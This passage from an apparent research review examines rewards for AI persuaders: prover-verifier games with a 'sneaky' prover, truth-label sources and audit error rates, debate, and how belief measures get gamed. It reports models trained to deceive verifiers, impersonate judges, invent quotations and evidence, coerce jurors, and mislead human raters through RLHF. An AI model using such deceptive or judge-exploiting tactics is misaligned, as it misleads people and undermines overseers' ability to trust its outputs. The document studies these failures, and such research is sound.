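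According to OpenAI, the prover trained with the signed relative reward achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for correctness-only training. Contractors checked the prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, and by the end they did as well as they had on the starting model's solutions.

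| Reward | Problems the model solved | How well people checked the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Convincingness only | Below 20% at the end of most rounds | No significant change between rounds (flawed pilot study) |
| Both, signed relative | About 60% | As well as for the starting model |

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". The starting model had already trained lightly on human-written mathematics, so its solutions were easy to read. Training for both goals kept them readable while accuracy rose. Kirchner and colleagues might also have found a better compromise by stopping the correctness-only training earlier, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

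The results for convincingness alone are less reliable because they come from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, who had a minute for each solution. The main study randomized the order of the rounds, but the pilot contractors judged them in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real difference between rounds or created a false one.

### How strong the verifier should be

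The method worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Training went much the same way with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. The prover continued to solve few problems, and its solutions filled up with slight variations of phrases such as "let us introduce some useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from one round to the next.

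The authors suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work. If the verifier closely resembles the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The authors also say that better settings might have made both extremes work.

Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack finished verifiers. None of these provers fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size after the initial round, at least within 8,000 steps. Some fooled a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round four.

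A designer who uses a simulated audience faces the same choice, and making that audience a larger model does not settle it. In the Old Bailey experiment by Wei and colleagues, the juror was a larger model than the prosecutor, but fabrication still rose steeply. That juror stayed fixed while the prosecutor trained, whereas the verifier in the mathematics experiments trained on every trick that had worked in earlier rounds.

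### What the sneaky role contributes

The theory behind the method rests on two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover always solves the problem correctly and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues consider a game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the prover then responds as well as it can. They prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold.

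The proof of soundness depends on the sneaky prover. If the verifier gave some credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would write that solution to get a higher reward. The verifier would then be making an error it could avoid by scoring differently, so the outcome would not be stable.

Without the sneaky prover, that argument fails. If the helpful prover always gets the answer right, a verifier that accepts everything makes no errors, and the prover already earns the highest possible reward. Neither can do better by changing, even though the verifier checks nothing. Similarly, an audience that only ever hears a truth-conditioned persuader could come to believe whatever it hears, which would serve it well until the persuader made a mistake or someone else spoke.

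The proof guarantees nothing about real models, because it assumes a prover that can produce any solution. The experiments show only that the verifier became more resistant to the particular attacks the researchers tried. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes limits on error that hold for every prover strategy from limits on average error over a set of tasks.

The drawback of the sneaky role is that it trains the model to deceive. One model plays both roles with the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and only the prompt differs. Training rewards it for convincing the verifier of falsehoods, and it got better at this. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate sneaky solutions piece by piece, the average piece became more sound over the rounds while the worst piece in each solution stayed very poor, so the errors were becoming fewer and easier to miss.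 Contractors also became worse at spotting them, although this finding comes from the same pilot study. Practice should have made contractors better over the month, so the decline is probably real unless they were tiring.

The helpful role's accuracy also dropped toward the end of each round, possibly because training the sneaky role changed the weights they shared. A designer could keep the sneaky role in a separate model and delete it after training. Kirchner and colleagues did train separate sneaky provers, but only to attack finished verifiers. They also suggest using the sneaky prover to supply flawed solutions for training models that find errors.

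### Later work on the cost of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because the prover's reasoning was also its explanation, so rewarding clear explanations limited how it could reason. They proposed training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee built this system. They trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, only for correct answers, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same starting model reached only 22.3%, though some of this gap may instead be due to the ordinary prover being unable to reason privately before writing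 its solution. Kim and Lee observed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test legibility on people.

When the solver's answer is wrong, the translator does best by presenting it just convincingly enough to beat the group's average score. The translator receives −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores below that average. If it scores above the average with a wrong answer, its reward is minus its lead over that average. A persuader assigned to a false claim has a similar incentive to argue badly on purpose. The translator can follow its incentive only if it can tell which answers are wrong, and Kim and Lee do not report whether it learned to.

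Training for correct answers may also make more advanced models harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 12 open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave two much smaller models increasingly long portions of this reasoning and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. The problems covered competition mathematics, graduate science and law-school logic.

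The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh of 12 for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first. The models differ in many ways besides how developers rewarded them, so the comparison does not show that rewarding correctness caused the pattern. The study also did not use human readers.

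### From arithmetic to belief

The mathematics experiments involve an easier task than the proposal does. A solution to a word problem contains everything a reader needs to check it, so a contractor with enough time could redo each step. The woman with the cold can't confirm from a chatbot's explanation that viruses cause colds, so she has to trust it or look elsewhere. Roytburg and colleagues found evidence of this difference in models. Reasoning that helped small models solve problems was also easier for them to verify in mathematics and logic, but the relationship was weaker when checking depended on facts.

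Contractors also had no opinion about the age of Shawna's father before they read the solution. They judged a text, whereas the proposal rewards changing a belief that someone already holds, perhaps firmly. The verifier's score shows only which solutions to a problem look better and isn't a probability, so the game, unlike the Brier rule, can't penalize a prover for making a reader more certain than the evidence justifies.

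People also had no part in the training. The prover learned to convince a small model, and contractors then found its solutions easier to check. The authors were surprised by how well this carried over to people. It is the most encouraging result here for anyone planning to train on a simulated audience. But it comes from one kind of problem, with rather standardized solutions, and each contractor read a single text and could not ask questions. For future work, the authors suggest a game with several exchanges in which the prover alternately tries to convince the verifier that an answer is true and that it is false.

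The label has the same weakness as the one in the proposal, because it depends only on the final answer. A solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct, so any pressure toward sound steps must come from the verifier.

Wei and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *ToMAP* all left the truth label out of their persuasion rewards. No published experiment appears to have added one, although such an experiment could exist under another name.

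Reedi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, compares persuasion and truth as objectives, though without training a model. Pairs of models argued for opposing answers to reading-comprehension questions before a model judge that couldn't see the text, and an automated search improved the debaters' prompts over 20 generations. The search rewarded either the debater whose side the judge chose or, in the other version, both debaters when the judge chose the correct answer. The drop in accuracy from old to new questions was up to 13.94% smaller for prompts selected for persuasion than for those selected for truth.

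The thesis is weak evidence about the proposal. Some of its comparisons used as few as three questions, and a small gap between old and new questions does not mean a prompt is accurate. The truth version also rewarded the debater defending the wrong answer for losing, so it selected partly for arguing badly. In an example run that selected for persuasion on 100 questions, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the search, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations.

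## Where truth labels come from and what they miss

Kirchner and colleagues labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key, but most claims that people argue about have no such key. The easiest substitute would be for the trainer to ask the audience after each exchange whether the claim is true and use the reply as the label.

### Why the judge cannot supply the label

The argument against this has four premises:

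1. Whatever sets the direction of the reward decides which beliefs the training spreads.
2. If the judge's final verdict sets the direction, the persuader earns most by making the judge certain, whether of a truth or of a falsehood.
3. A lone persuader can get a judge to accept false claims.
4. Reinforcement learning finds ways to do so.

If all four hold, the label has to come from something the persuader cannot influence.

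The first premise follows from the signed-shift formula, where s alone determines whether a given shift earns or loses reward. The second follows by arithmetic. Suppose the judge's own verdict sets s, which is +1 if her final belief is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. The pill seller lowers the woman's belief that antibiotics do not cure colds from 0.3 to 0.1. He loses 0.2 if the label comes from medicine, but gains 0.2 if it comes from her verdict, because s is then −1.

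In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was defending the right answer only half the time. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one.

The fourth has good support from mathematics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind on competition-style problems and rewarded it based only on a weaker model's verdict on each solution. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions included text impersonating the judge or an opponent. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also warns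 that models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit mathematics graders that have had no special preparation.

Lighter training may not do this. When Arnesen and colleagues trained an adviser on the judge's confidence, the judge's agreement with it rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not fall. The third premise also assumes that nobody argues against the persuader. An opponent might expose a false argument. Debate, the main alternative to outside labels, relies on this.

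### Five sources of labels

A trainer who wants outside labels can get them from at least five places.

| Source | Claims it covers | Cost | Delay | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and unit tests | Mathematics and code that someone has stated formally | High to write, very low to run | None once written | The formal version does not match the claim |
| Answer keys | Exam-style questions | Experts' time to write and check | None, but keys age | Wrong, ambiguous or outdated answers |
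| Resolved forecasts | Events with a date and a clear outcome | Low | Until the event | Vague terms for deciding the outcome |
| Expert consensus | Established questions in medicine and science | Low if already published, otherwise high | Often years | Consensus changes |
| Published fact-checks | Public claims that checkers chose to examine | High for the checker, low for the trainer | Until after the claim has spread | Scales that resist a true/false reading |

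Formal proofs give the most reliable labels. A program can check one without any judgment, but a person still has to translate the claim into formal terms, and some claims, such as that antibiotics don't work against colds, can't be formally proved. Tests of computer code have a similar weakness, because a program can pass a poor test without doing what the task asked. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded by automatic tests, revised 28 of the previous version's 89 tasks (31%), according to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model. The revised tasks did not necessarily have wrong labels, but that is a lot of revision for a benchmark graded automatically.

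Resolved forecasts can label claims that were uncertain when the persuader argued for them. A persuader could argue in October that the flu season will peak before January, and the trainer could label the claim in spring. Using past events removes the wait, but the outcome may be in the persuader's training data, and the audience may remember it. A claim can also turn out false even when 0.7 was the right probability for it, which is a reason to pair these labels with the Brier rule.

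The truth label for the claim about antibiotics and colds comes from expert consensus. Errors in expert consensus are harder to count than errors in an answer key, because an auditor needs a better authority than the experts. Medical exam keys offer an indirect check, since they mostly restate what experts agreed on when the exam was written.

### What audits have found

Answer keys can be wrong even when experts write and check them carefully. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. That figure counts any kind of error, so the share with wrong answers may be smaller. The problems take specialists hours or days to solve, which makes mistakes hard to notice.

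Ordinary exam questions do better on average, but subjects differ widely. *Jais 3* audited 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks and removed 5.3% of them. It removed 0.6% of a set about culture and 18.2% of a medical one.

Two other audits found many errors in medical labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) covers 1,047 test questions that ask a model to calculate a medical score or measurement. Five copies of a model auditor reviewed each question, and at least four found the label suspicious in 279 cases, or 26.6%. Physicians reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the auditor on all seven. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a model checked the answer keys to 612 medical exam questions, and a second reviewer defended the published answer whenever the first objected. The objection survived in 125 cases, or about 20%.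 Most of the 612 were questions that leading models had missed or disagreed about, so the error rate for the whole exam is probably well below 20%. One of the audit's categories was "outdated", because a correct answer can become wrong by the time it is used for training.

These audits can miss a wrong answer key when all the models agree with it. The *Jais 3* audit covered only questions that at least one strong model had answered wrongly, so it could not find such errors. A persuader is most likely to spread these errors, because the model would give the false answer anyway and the label rewards it for convincing others. *From Small to Large* partly addresses this by including 60 random questions on which every model had matched the key.

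The measured error rate also depends on the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of labels from people who chose the better of two chatbot replies. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. Those labels record preferences, and auditors would probably agree more about facts.

Having experts recheck every label is expensive. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a cheaper way to check 4,917 labels of word meanings in sentences. Several models ranked the labels by how strongly their predictions contradicted them, and human experts examined only the most suspicious. The corrected set differs from the earlier labels on 211 items. A trainer could check truth labels the same way, provided that people make the final decision, because models would introduce their shared errors into the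 labels.

### Whether fact-checkers agree

Among sources of truth labels, published fact-checks come closest to the claims people argue about. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared 11,639 articles from the American fact-checking site Snopes with 10,710 from another, PolitiFact, and found 749 claims that both had examined. The sites' ratings differed on 228, or 30%. However, the journalism institute Poynter (2023) reported that only one conflict remained after the researchers adjusted for systematic differences between the sites.

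That conflict was about a statement by Ben Carson, a Republican presidential candidate, that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose citizenship and be deported. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it Mostly False. The sites disagreed about what "anyone" meant, and a truth label cannot settle that unless someone first rewrites the claim more precisely.

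The agreement is encouraging, but the two sites checked few of the same claims. Most claims in these collections have a verdict from only one site, so the comparison cannot show how reliable those verdicts are.

Converting graded ratings into true or false can make small differences between fact-checkers look like contradictions. Poynter (2017) criticized reports that two fact-checkers had given opposite ratings to 14 of 70 statements. The researchers had split each site's graded scale in half, so neighboring ratings could land on opposite sides. On the original scales, no statement was rated completely true by one site and completely false by the other. A trainer who turns graded ratings into s = +1 or −1 would also split the scale this way, and would reward full certainty about claims that the checker called half true.

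The ratings also mix different kinds of judgment. *VeriTaS* (2026), a collection of fact-checked claims, gives "legend" and "three Pinocchios" as examples. It has separate labels for several properties, including whether the claim is true and whether missing context creates a false impression. Separate labels would let a trainer mark "antibiotics do not help a sore throat" as misleading instead of true. Other organizations, including Full Fact in Britain, write their verdicts as one or more sentences, according to *Show Me the Work* (2025). Some of the fact-checkers interviewed for that paper found it hard to explain how they reached a verdict and referred to instinct, though they pointed to evidence when pressed. A trainer would have to turn the written verdicts into numbers, which could introduce errors.

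### How wrong labels change what the persuader learns

Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, at random. Under the signed-shift rule, this has the same effect as uncertainty in the persuader, and the average reward for a true claim is (1 − 2e)(m1 − m0). An error rate of 5% therefore shrinks the reward by 10%, and an error rate of 20% shrinks it by 40%. Random errors make the training signal weaker and noisier, but as long as e is below a half, the persuader still does best by moving people toward the truth.

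The other rules can reward a persuader for leaving its audience short of the truth, or even for arguing against it. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a persuader that is certain of a claim earns the most under the Brier rule by leaving the audience's belief at 0.95. Under the positive-only rule, it earns more by arguing against a true claim whenever the audience's belief is already above 0.95.

Where the label errors fall matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims have wrong labels, and a persuader can move any audience by 0.4 in whichever direction it argues. A persuader that always argues for the truth gains 0.4 on each of the 950 correctly labeled claims and loses 0.4 on each of the other 50, for a total of 360 under the signed-shift rule. The table compares this with a persuader that argues against the truth in one of the ten fields and for it in the other nine. In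 the first row, that field can be any of the ten. In the other rows, it is the field with the wrong labels.

| Where the 50 wrong labels are | Argues for the truth everywhere | Argues against the truth in one field |
|---|---|---|
| Five in each of ten fields of 100 claims | 360 | 288 |
| All in one field of 100 claims | 360 | 360 |
| All in one field of 80 claims | 360 | 376 |
| All in one field of 50 claims | 360 | 400 |

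An audit of the whole set would find 5% errors in every row. Arguing for the truth gets the highest reward when the errors are scattered, but spreading the errors gets more reward when they make up more than half of a field. In the third row, the persuader gets the most reward by arguing against the truth on all 80 claims, including the 30 with correct labels, and it would probably argue the same way about new claims in that field.

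The persuader can learn this only if it can recognize what the wrong labels have in common. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traces errors to mechanical labeling rules, mistakes inherited from older datasets, and ambiguous questions. Mechanical rules are likely to produce clusters of similar errors, because a rule that mislabels one question tends to mislabel others like it. Some of the errors in the medical calculation questions came from combining a patient's details incorrectly, and a wrong formula would affect every question that uses it. Land adds that benchmark developers freeze labels at release and that others copy them, errors included.

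The evidence on whether models pick up such errors is mixed. Land found that one reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because it had trained on them. But the old word-meaning labels had been public for years, and when experts corrected 211 of them, GPT-5.5's score changed from wrong to right on 190 items and from right to wrong on five. Exposure to the wrong labels had evidently not taught it to repeat them. Neither study tested rewarding a model directly for agreeing with wrong labels, which is a stronger pressure.

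No benchmark in these audits had errors in more than half of its questions, but a narrow topic within one could. A trainer should therefore measure the error rate separately for each topic and each labeling method, and drop any group where it approaches half.

### Labeled claims are the settled ones

Fact-checkers usually choose claims that look doubtful, which affects what a persuader can learn from their verdicts. *Fact-check?* (2026) uses the *FACTors* (2025) dataset to examine the verdicts of 39 organizations. Of 115,952 claims rated on a scale from true to false, only 8% were rated true, and 11% were rated true or mostly true. The proportion varies with which claims each organization chooses. Snopes rated 29% of its claims true or mostly true, compared with 11% for PolitiFact.

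If 8% of the training claims were true and the rest false, a persuader that argued against every claim without evaluating any evidence would earn 84% as much reward as one that always knew the answer. Replacing half the claims with their negations would keep the model from succeeding by arguing against everything, but it could still learn to argue against anything that sounds like a rumor.

Exam writers select claims too, because they want questions with one defensible answer. Auditors then remove ambiguous questions, which makes the labels more accurate and the remaining claims more settled. *VeriTaS* discarded the 318 claims on which its models' ratings differed most. These decisions are sensible for a test, but together they leave a persuader with training data that contains few of the claims on which careful people disagree.

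Some fact-checking systems allow for such claims. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a model can judge that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. A program then accepts a "supported" verdict only if the model has cited a supporting passage with a confidence of at least 0.6 and judged that the evidence covers the whole claim. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This reduces label errors but leaves fewer claims with a usable label.

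If the reward needs s to be +1 or −1, the trainer would have to discard claims rated "conflicting evidence" or assign them one of the two values. Claims without a true or false label are often the ones where persuasion matters most. They include political positions like those in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and rumors about a new disease, which may spread for weeks before anyone can rate them. The reward never covers such claims, so a persuader's behavior on them depends on how its training generalizes.

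### Debate as a rival to labels

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Training rewards the copy whose answer the judge picks, so nobody has to supply the right answer. The method assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a lie when an opponent is looking for the lie.

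*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, the single-adviser method. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), which the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In the main tests, the researchers had the model draft 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a separate model rated most persuasive.

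Arnesen and colleagues used similar stories but trained their debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It argued against copies of itself, and training favored speeches that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to be less inclined to agree with a lone adviser.

| Experiment | Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
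|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Language model | – | 68% | 77% |

For this proposal, the effect of greater persuasiveness matters more than the gap between methods. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness helped advisers more when they defended the wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training advisers had no measurable effect.

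The trained debater also quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, and its success carried over to a judge it had not trained against, while the trained adviser mostly repeated itself. Competition probably discouraged low-effort tactics, but the debaters' replies to each other contributed little. Showing the judge two independent advisers, one for each answer, gave 75% accuracy, close to the 77% for debate, so much of the benefit came from hearing both sides.

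Khan and colleagues warn that without the genuine quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. The woman with the cold would need a similar safeguard, such as a tool that confirms a clinical trial exists and found what the chatbot claims.

Results since then have been less uniform. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, without training them. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge ruled on it. Compared with a single adviser, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. The same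 researchers added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Limited evidence suggests that debate helps people more reliably than it helps AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics. About half of the participants began with a false belief. Debate raised the share who chose the correct statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement on related claims that the debate had not covered, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could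 be due to chance.

### The newest training results

Kenton and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent would prevent the decline they had seen when they trained a model only on a judge's verdict. The same model played both solver and critic. The critic read each solution and argued against it, and the judge then ruled eight times. If six of the eight rulings favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

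The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. The critic's gain of about 2 percentage points is small, and the 77.3% figure comes from one training run. Its larger advantage was that accuracy stayed near its peak, while the lone solver's fell. This matters because a trainer without labels cannot see when accuracy is falling and so cannot know when to stop.

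The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, but the solver then also began using capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players.

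They also ran a small experiment with a reward close to the proposal. They kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions and refuting wrong ones. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions instead, it learned to do so reasonably well, so it could often tell which solutions were right but had trouble persuading the judge. The judge's rulings may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too reluctant to change its first assessment. The researchers did not analyze the critic's arguments in detail, so it is unclear whether the critic improved by honest means. The experiment used only mathematics and a model judge, but it suggests that a truth-conditioned reward could be hard to learn from even when the labels are good.

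When researchers assign the sides in a debate, half of the debaters defend a wrong answer and are rewarded if they win. A truth-conditioned reward never rewards persuading people of a wrong answer if its labels are right. Debate can also train models on disputed claims that have no label, but researchers have measured debate's success only on questions with known answers, so its accuracy on disputed claims is unknown.

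A trainer could also combine the two by using debate to produce labels. If judges' errors were random, the share of the reward preserved would be 1 − 2e, where e is the judges' error rate. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time, which would preserve 76% of the reward. Model judges were right 76% of the time, which would preserve 52%, and model judges with a single adviser would preserve only 8%. Discarding the answers about which people were less than 75% confident would leave 65% of the questions, but accuracy on those would be 94%, which would preserve 88% of their reward.

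When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly. Wrong labels would therefore be concentrated on questions where the truth is hard to argue for, and a persuader trained on them would learn to argue for the wrong answer on those questions.

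## Who measures the change of belief, and how the measure is gamed

The measurement of belief records how a listener reacted to the persuader's argument, so it has to come from someone who has seen that argument, unlike the truth label. A persuader can therefore raise its reward either by changing what people believe or by changing only the measurement, and the reward formulas don't distinguish between the two.

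### Four measurements of belief

When a trainer reports that the woman with the cold went from 0.3 to 0.7, the second number could be any of four things.

| Measurement | How the trainer gets it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Her lasting belief | Ask her again weeks or months later | Little, but it comes too late to reward each attempt |
| Her answer right after the talk | Ask her as the conversation ends | Fading, politeness, careless answers |
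| A predicted answer | Run a reward model trained on earlier listeners' answers | Reactions to kinds of message that earlier listeners never saw |
| A simulated listener's probability | Ask a language model that plays her part | Every way in which the model differs from her |

Each measurement is easier to make than the one above it but further from what the trainer wants to know. Asking people right after the conversation seems to overstate lasting belief more on some subjects than on others. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that most of the effect on policy opinions had gone when they contacted people again months later. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites research on conspiracy beliefs in which the effect of talking to a model lasted for weeks. None of the experiments that trained persuaders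 on simulated listeners could measure fading, because a simulated listener has no time between conversations in which to forget.

Reported belief can also change within minutes. Moore and colleagues asked Americans to rate a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, then to rate it again after each message from GPT-5, which argued against their starting view. They grouped 84 of these records by shape. In 44, belief barely moved, with an average shift of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40, belief moved a long way early and then drifted partly back, ending 0.44 from where it began. A trainer who measured those people at the peak would record a larger shift than one who waited two more messages. A persuader that can decide when to end the conversation may learn to stop at the peak.

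Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change how people answer, and that some participants may settle on a number to be consistent. Answers also drift for reasons unrelated to the argument, so the researchers had a control group discuss something irrelevant, such as whether dogs are better than cats, between ratings of the main statement. A trainer who rewards the raw difference between two answers credits the persuader with this drift.

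A reward model that predicts people's beliefs adds another source of error. It is trained on conversations with earlier persuaders, so its predictions are least reliable for messages unlike those in its data, and reinforcement learning can push the new persuader toward such messages if they score highly. The reward model also inherits flaws in its data, so one trained on answers given at the end of a conversation predicts beliefs that may not last.

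With a simulated listener, human answers need not enter the training at all. The Old Bailey prosecutor never had to convince a person.

### What the truth condition does to tricks

Let the measured shift toward the persuader's side be e + t, where e comes from evidence that bears on the claim. The rest, t, comes from tricks that would move the measurement just as far if the claim were false, such as flattery, a confident tone or length. An outcome-only reward equals e + t for every claim.

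The signed-shift rule multiplies the sum e + t by the label s, giving s(e + t). If the persuader knows that the claim is true, s is +1 and its tricks add t to the reward, just as they would with no truth condition. If it thinks the claim is true with probability p, it expects the tricks to add t with probability p and subtract t otherwise, for an average of (2p − 1)t. This average is zero when p is 0.5 and negative when the claim is probably false.

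The next table shows what a trick adds to the average reward under each rule. Evidence alone would raise the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.6. The trick raises it to 0.9, so t is 0.3.

| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Signed shift | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gated or positive-only | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Brier | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

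The Brier rule discourages tricks that push the judge's belief in a claim past the persuader's own probability. When the claim is certainly true, the judge's belief can't go too high, so a trick that raises it earns reward under every rule.

This is a problem for a trainer who uses only well-established facts that the model already knows, because p is close to 1 for those claims, and that is where the truth condition discourages tricks least. The condition removes the reward for convincing people of falsehoods, as intended, but the persuader can still use tricks on the judge whenever its conclusion is right.

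The Old Bailey experiment shows what that pressure can produce. Its prosecutor was rewarded by the same formula as a persuader that only argued for claims labeled true. Besides inventing evidence, the prosecutor learned to press the juror directly with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which Wei and colleagues call belief coercion. If each trial had been labeled with whether the defendant was guilty, the prosecutor would have lost reward for convicting innocent defendants, but it would still have earned as much as before for pressing the juror to convict guilty ones.

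To see which tactics the reward favored, they had a model look for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 simulated trials, then measured how strongly each was associated with a higher final probability of conviction, adjusting for the case, the prosecutor model and its instructions. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations, and logical appeals had a positive one too. These are correlations, but training had also amplified those three dishonest strategies the most.

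The Qwen model that played the juror also searched the speeches for dishonest strategies. It may have missed the same tricks in both roles, so there could be more manipulation than the audit found.

Some tricks that work on a model would also work on a person. Flattery may well persuade the woman with the cold. A demand that she update her belief probably would not, and neither would text impersonating the judge, which the solver in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues learned to write. A persuader that relies on tricks that work only on a model is rewarded without changing anyone's belief.

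### When the judges are people

A trainer might try to solve the problem by making the measure match human judgment more closely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a model trains on a measure that already matches human judgment well. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model or other cheap substitute stands in for human ratings.

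The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from public votes on chatbot replies. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

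The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Because testers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This substitute for human ratings correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. A program's actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

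Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three setups.

| | Passages, reward from judged arguments | Passages, reward from chatbot votes | Programs |
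|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

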